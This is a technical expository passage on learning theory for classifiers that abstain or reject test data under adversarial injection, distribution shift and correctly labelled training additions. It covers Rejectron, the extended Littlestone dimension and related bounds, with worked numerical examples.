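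Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, determined the smallest combined number of mistakes and abstentions that a deterministic learner can guarantee for any class, given a budget of $k$ mistakes. They start from Littlestone's mistake tree and mark one label at every branching point. If the learner predicts, the adversary declares the opposite label true, as before. If the learner abstains, the adversary reveals the marked label. The extended Littlestone dimension for budget $k$ is the largest $m$ for which some tree makes every such game last at least $m$ rounds. The learner makes a mistake or abstains in each of these rounds, and the best deterministic learner never has more than $m$ of them.

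For $n$ thresholds, the dimension is the largest $m$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1} \binom{m}{i} \leq n.$$

With a million thresholds, this gives the following totals:

| Mistakes allowed | Mistakes and abstentions together, worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 4 | 42 |
| 9 | 20 |
| 13 or more | 19 |

On a finite grid, allowing a few mistakes therefore prevents many abstentions. But the totals grow as the grid becomes finer, and for thresholds at every point of $[0,1]$ the dimension is infinite for every $k$. Some classes have no such trade-off. If a rule may give label 1 to at most five points of an infinite set, a learner allowed five mistakes never needs to abstain, but an adversary can make a learner allowed only four abstain any number of times.

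Goel and colleagues identify the fully adversarial stream as the key difference between these models and theirs. When the learner is penalized for abstaining on injections, its guarantee depends on the size of the class or on a quantity related to the Littlestone dimension. Removing this penalty allows guarantees in terms of the VC dimension.

### Seeing the whole test set at once

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, kept free abstention on injected examples but gave up the stream. Their learner trains on $n$ labelled clean examples and chooses a classifier $h$. Nature then draws $n$ clean test examples, and an adversary who knows everything so far may replace any number of them. The learner sees the whole test set, without labels, before it decides which examples to reject. Two error rates measure its performance:

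- the test error rate, the share of test examples that it accepts and labels wrongly;
- the false rejection rate, the share of the original clean test examples that it would reject.

The false rejection rate also covers clean examples that the adversary replaced, so the adversary can't lower it by removing them. Rejecting a replacement carries no penalty in itself.

When the test points arrive in a batch, the learner gets no labels for them, so it can't find out about its mistakes as it would in a stream. An adversary who finds one point where $h$ errs can fill the test set with copies of it, so the learner has to look at the test set before deciding where to abstain. Suppose that the target is a single interval and all the training labels are 0. The true interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring training examples. If the learner abstains in every gap that contains more than 100 test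 examples and predicts 0 elsewhere, it makes at most 100 errors, because the interval fits in one gap. The neighbour rule would predict 0 in every gap and could be wrong on the entire test set.

For a general class, the learner, called Rejectron, looks for suspicious disagreements in the same spirit:

1. It picks a classifier $h$ from the class that fits all the training labels.
2. It searches for another classifier $c$ that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test set, counting only examples it still accepts.
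3. If it finds one, it rejects every point on which $c$ and $h$ differ and searches again.
4. When no such $c$ is left, it predicts with $h$ on everything it has not rejected.

The test error rate is at most $\varepsilon$. The target is itself a candidate for $c$, so the search would not have stopped if $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test set. Each search removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test set, so the learner uses fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ classifiers to define the rejected region. Because this region has such a simple description and contains none of the $n$ clean training examples, it is unlikely to contain many fresh ones, and the false rejection rate is about $d/(\varepsilon n)$, up to logarithms.

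Setting $\varepsilon$ to about $\sqrt{d/n}$ balances the two rates and gives about $\sqrt{dn}$ errors of each kind on a test set of $n$ examples. This is the same growth as the $\sqrt{dT}$ rate for streams with an unknown distribution and an oblivious adversary. The explicit constants are also similar. For $d = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, the theorem bounds test errors and false rejections at about 20,500 each. The bound on the simple weighted-history learner's total over a million rounds is about 43,000.

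Knowing the clean distribution helps much less in a batch than in a stream. In a stream, it reduces the total from order $\sqrt{dT}$ to order $d \log T$. For a batch, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ on the sum of the two rates. This bound holds even when the clean and test distributions are both fixed in advance, so the learner could know them exactly.

An example with VC dimension 1 shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that 1,000 rare points each have a clean probability of one in a million, and that all other clean examples are copies of one common point. One rare point, chosen at random, has label 1, and everything else has label 0. The test set contains 1,000 copies of each rare point. A million training examples miss about 368 of the rare points, and the probability that they miss the one with label 1 is 0.37. If they do, the learner can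 abstain on all the missing points, which means rejecting about 368 in every million clean examples, or it can predict 0 on them and make 1,000 test errors. Even if it knows the probabilities, it can't tell which point has label 1. In a stream, it could predict 0 until its first mistake, which would identify that point.

Rejectron is easier to run than the general stream learners. Each search takes one call to a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on a labelled data set, and in the example with $d = 10$ it performs at most 48 successful searches. That routine can be intractable even for simple classes, but practitioners have off-the-shelf substitutes. Goldwasser and colleagues trained on handwritten lower-case letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. A variant of the method that ignores the training labels rejected mostly capitals and was accurate on the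 letters it accepted.

Batches suit some applications, such as a nightly review of images already posted on a website. Goel and colleagues developed the stream model partly because a learner often can't wait for the entire test set.

### A fixed price in the batch model

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put the charge for every abstention back into the batch model, at a fixed price $\alpha$ that is lower than the price of an error. If the learner abstains on test example $x_i$ with probability $a_i$, its average loss when the target is $g$ is

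$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\alpha\, a_i + (1-a_i)\,\mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \neq h(x_i)]\Big).$$

The target is unknown but lies in the version space left by the training data, so the learner chooses the probabilities $a_i$ that minimize the largest loss any hypothesis in that space could produce. It can compute these probabilities without knowing which test examples the adversary replaced.

One option is to abstain on exactly the replaced examples. Although the learner can't identify that option, it is among the choices that the minimization covers, so the learner's worst-case loss is no higher. On the remaining examples, which are clean, any two hypotheses that fit the training data rarely disagree. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is therefore at most

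$$\alpha \cdot (\text{share of test examples replaced}) + \frac{2d \log_2(2n) + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For $d = 10$, $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about 0.0004, or 425 errors in a million. It shrinks like $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors, instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$. But if $\alpha = 0.1$ and the adversary replaces half the test set, the first term is 0.05, the same loss as 50,000 errors.

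The better rate doesn't contradict the lower bound of Goldwasser and colleagues, because Kalai and Kanade measure abstentions only on the actual test set. In the example with the rare points, the adversary replaced nearly all the test examples, so their bound allows a loss of $\alpha$ on almost every one. The learner can reject the 368 missing points and stay within the bound. The 2020 model makes no such allowance, because it measures how often the same rejections would fall on clean data.

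### Rejecting the whole test set

A coarser kind of abstention can make learning faster. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) let the learner either reject the whole test set or accept it and label every point. With high probability, the learner must accept if the test distribution equals the training distribution, and its error on the test distribution must be at most $\varepsilon$ whenever it accepts.

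Deciding whether to reject a whole test set is no harder than rejecting individual examples. A learner that can reject individual examples checks what share of the test set it would reject, and rejects the whole set if that share is too large. When the training and test distributions match, the share is small, so the learner accepts the set. It must then predict on the few examples it would have rejected, but these can add only a few errors.

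For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the centre of a Gaussian training distribution, one efficient method locates the boundary precisely enough that few training examples fall in the disagreement region. It then accepts the test set only if few test examples fall there. Boundaries far from the centre are harder to locate, because nearly all the training labels are the same. The learner instead compares averages of products of the coordinates in the training and test sets, and if they match, it can safely predict the common label. In $p$ dimensions the combined algorithm takes time $p^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$. For convex sets under a Gaussian, however, any learner of this kind needs time exponential in $p$, whereas ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly $\sqrt{p}$.

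Without assumptions about the training distribution, learning to reject whole test sets is as hard as learning to reject individual examples. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* by converting any learner of the first kind into one of the second, with a polynomial increase in time and data.

If the original learner accepts, the new one uses its classifier. If the original learner often rejects, it can tell the two distributions apart, but only from a whole set of $m$ examples. Suppose it accepts sets from the training distribution at least 99% of the time and sets from the test distribution at most 98% of the time. If we replace the training examples in a set with test examples one by one, the acceptance probability falls by at least 0.01 in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by $0.01/m$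 or more. Fixing the other $m-1$ examples at suitable values then turns the learner into a very weak test for a single example.

Boosting, a standard technique for combining weak rules into a strong one, would normally reweight the data and repeat. But the original learner might then accept a reweighted test set, and its classifier could be poor on the real one. The new proof instead divides the examples into regions and runs the original learner again within each. The process stops with regions of the following kinds:

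- Where the original learner accepts, the new one uses its classifier for that region.
- Where test examples vastly outnumber training examples, it rejects.
- Where training examples vastly outnumber test examples, it predicts an arbitrary label, since few test examples fall there.

The learner rejects points in a region only if the region's training probability is at most $\varepsilon$ times its test probability. The test probabilities of disjoint regions add up to at most 1, so the learner rejects at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of clean examples.

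The conversion also transfers hardness results. An efficient learner that handles linear classifiers under every training distribution, and accepts or rejects each test set as a whole, would solve a long-standing open problem about learning logical formulas. If the learner can instead request labels for points of its choice before it sees the test set, it can learn linear classifiers efficiently.

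In the injection model, rejecting everything at once would be a poor defence, because an adversary could contaminate a small part of the stream and make the learner abstain on all the clean examples too.

### Correctly labelled additions to the training data

In the last variant, studied by Larsen and colleagues, the adversary adds correctly labelled examples to the training data but none to the test set. Unlike the attacker in clean-label poisoning, it doesn't see the test point. The added examples can make the one-inclusion graph algorithm perform badly, but with $n$ clean examples, any rule that picks a hypothesis consistent with all the labels keeps its error of order $d\log(n/d)/n$. Such a rule is a form of empirical risk minimization, which chooses a hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training data.

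The proof relies on the fact that a hypothesis that fits all the labels also fits the labels of the $n$ clean examples. The standard theorem for independent draws covers every hypothesis that fits the clean examples, including whichever one the adversary steers the learner towards. Goldwasser and colleagues had made a similar observation about Rejectron, whose bounds still hold, with a small adjustment, when correctly labelled examples are added to its training set.

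On clean data, voting methods do better than this. They train several consistent classifiers on different parts of the data and follow the majority, which reduces the error to order $d/n$. For $d = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, ignoring constants, that is one error in 100,000 instead of one in about 8,700. Larsen and colleagues show that a few added examples can eliminate this advantage.

In their construction, every true label is 0, and the clean examples come from a set of points slightly too large for the sample to cover. The adversary finds $d$ points that the sample missed, then adds copies of a special example that encodes them. Given this example, the training method picks a hypothesis that labels only those $d$ points 1, which is consistent with all the data. If most parts of the data contain a copy, the majority vote is wrong on all $d$ points. For a method that splits the data into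 three parts, six copies are enough. This training method is contrived, but a similar construction works against one that picks a consistent hypothesis at random. Larsen and colleagues leave open whether any learner can achieve order $d/n$ in this model.

### Why consistency is not enough in a stream

In the prediction game, a learner would do well on clean rounds by predicting with any consistent hypothesis. Summing $d\ln(n/d)/n$ for $d = 10$ over a million clean rounds gives about 660 mistakes, apart from constants. The learner wouldn't have to abstain or know the clean distribution, and this bound on clean-round mistakes would hold against an adaptive adversary.

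But the theorem bounds only the probability of an error on a new clean example. An injected example can lie where the chosen hypothesis is wrong, however unlikely clean examples are to fall there. For thresholds, the midpoint adversary makes every consistent rule err half the time.

The tree paths show the same difference, even though the adversary there draws its examples at random. The learner that predicts 0 on every risky round always follows a consistent hypothesis, but it makes roughly 632 mistakes. At most one of them falls in the clean block, so a test on clean examples alone would miss nearly all of them.
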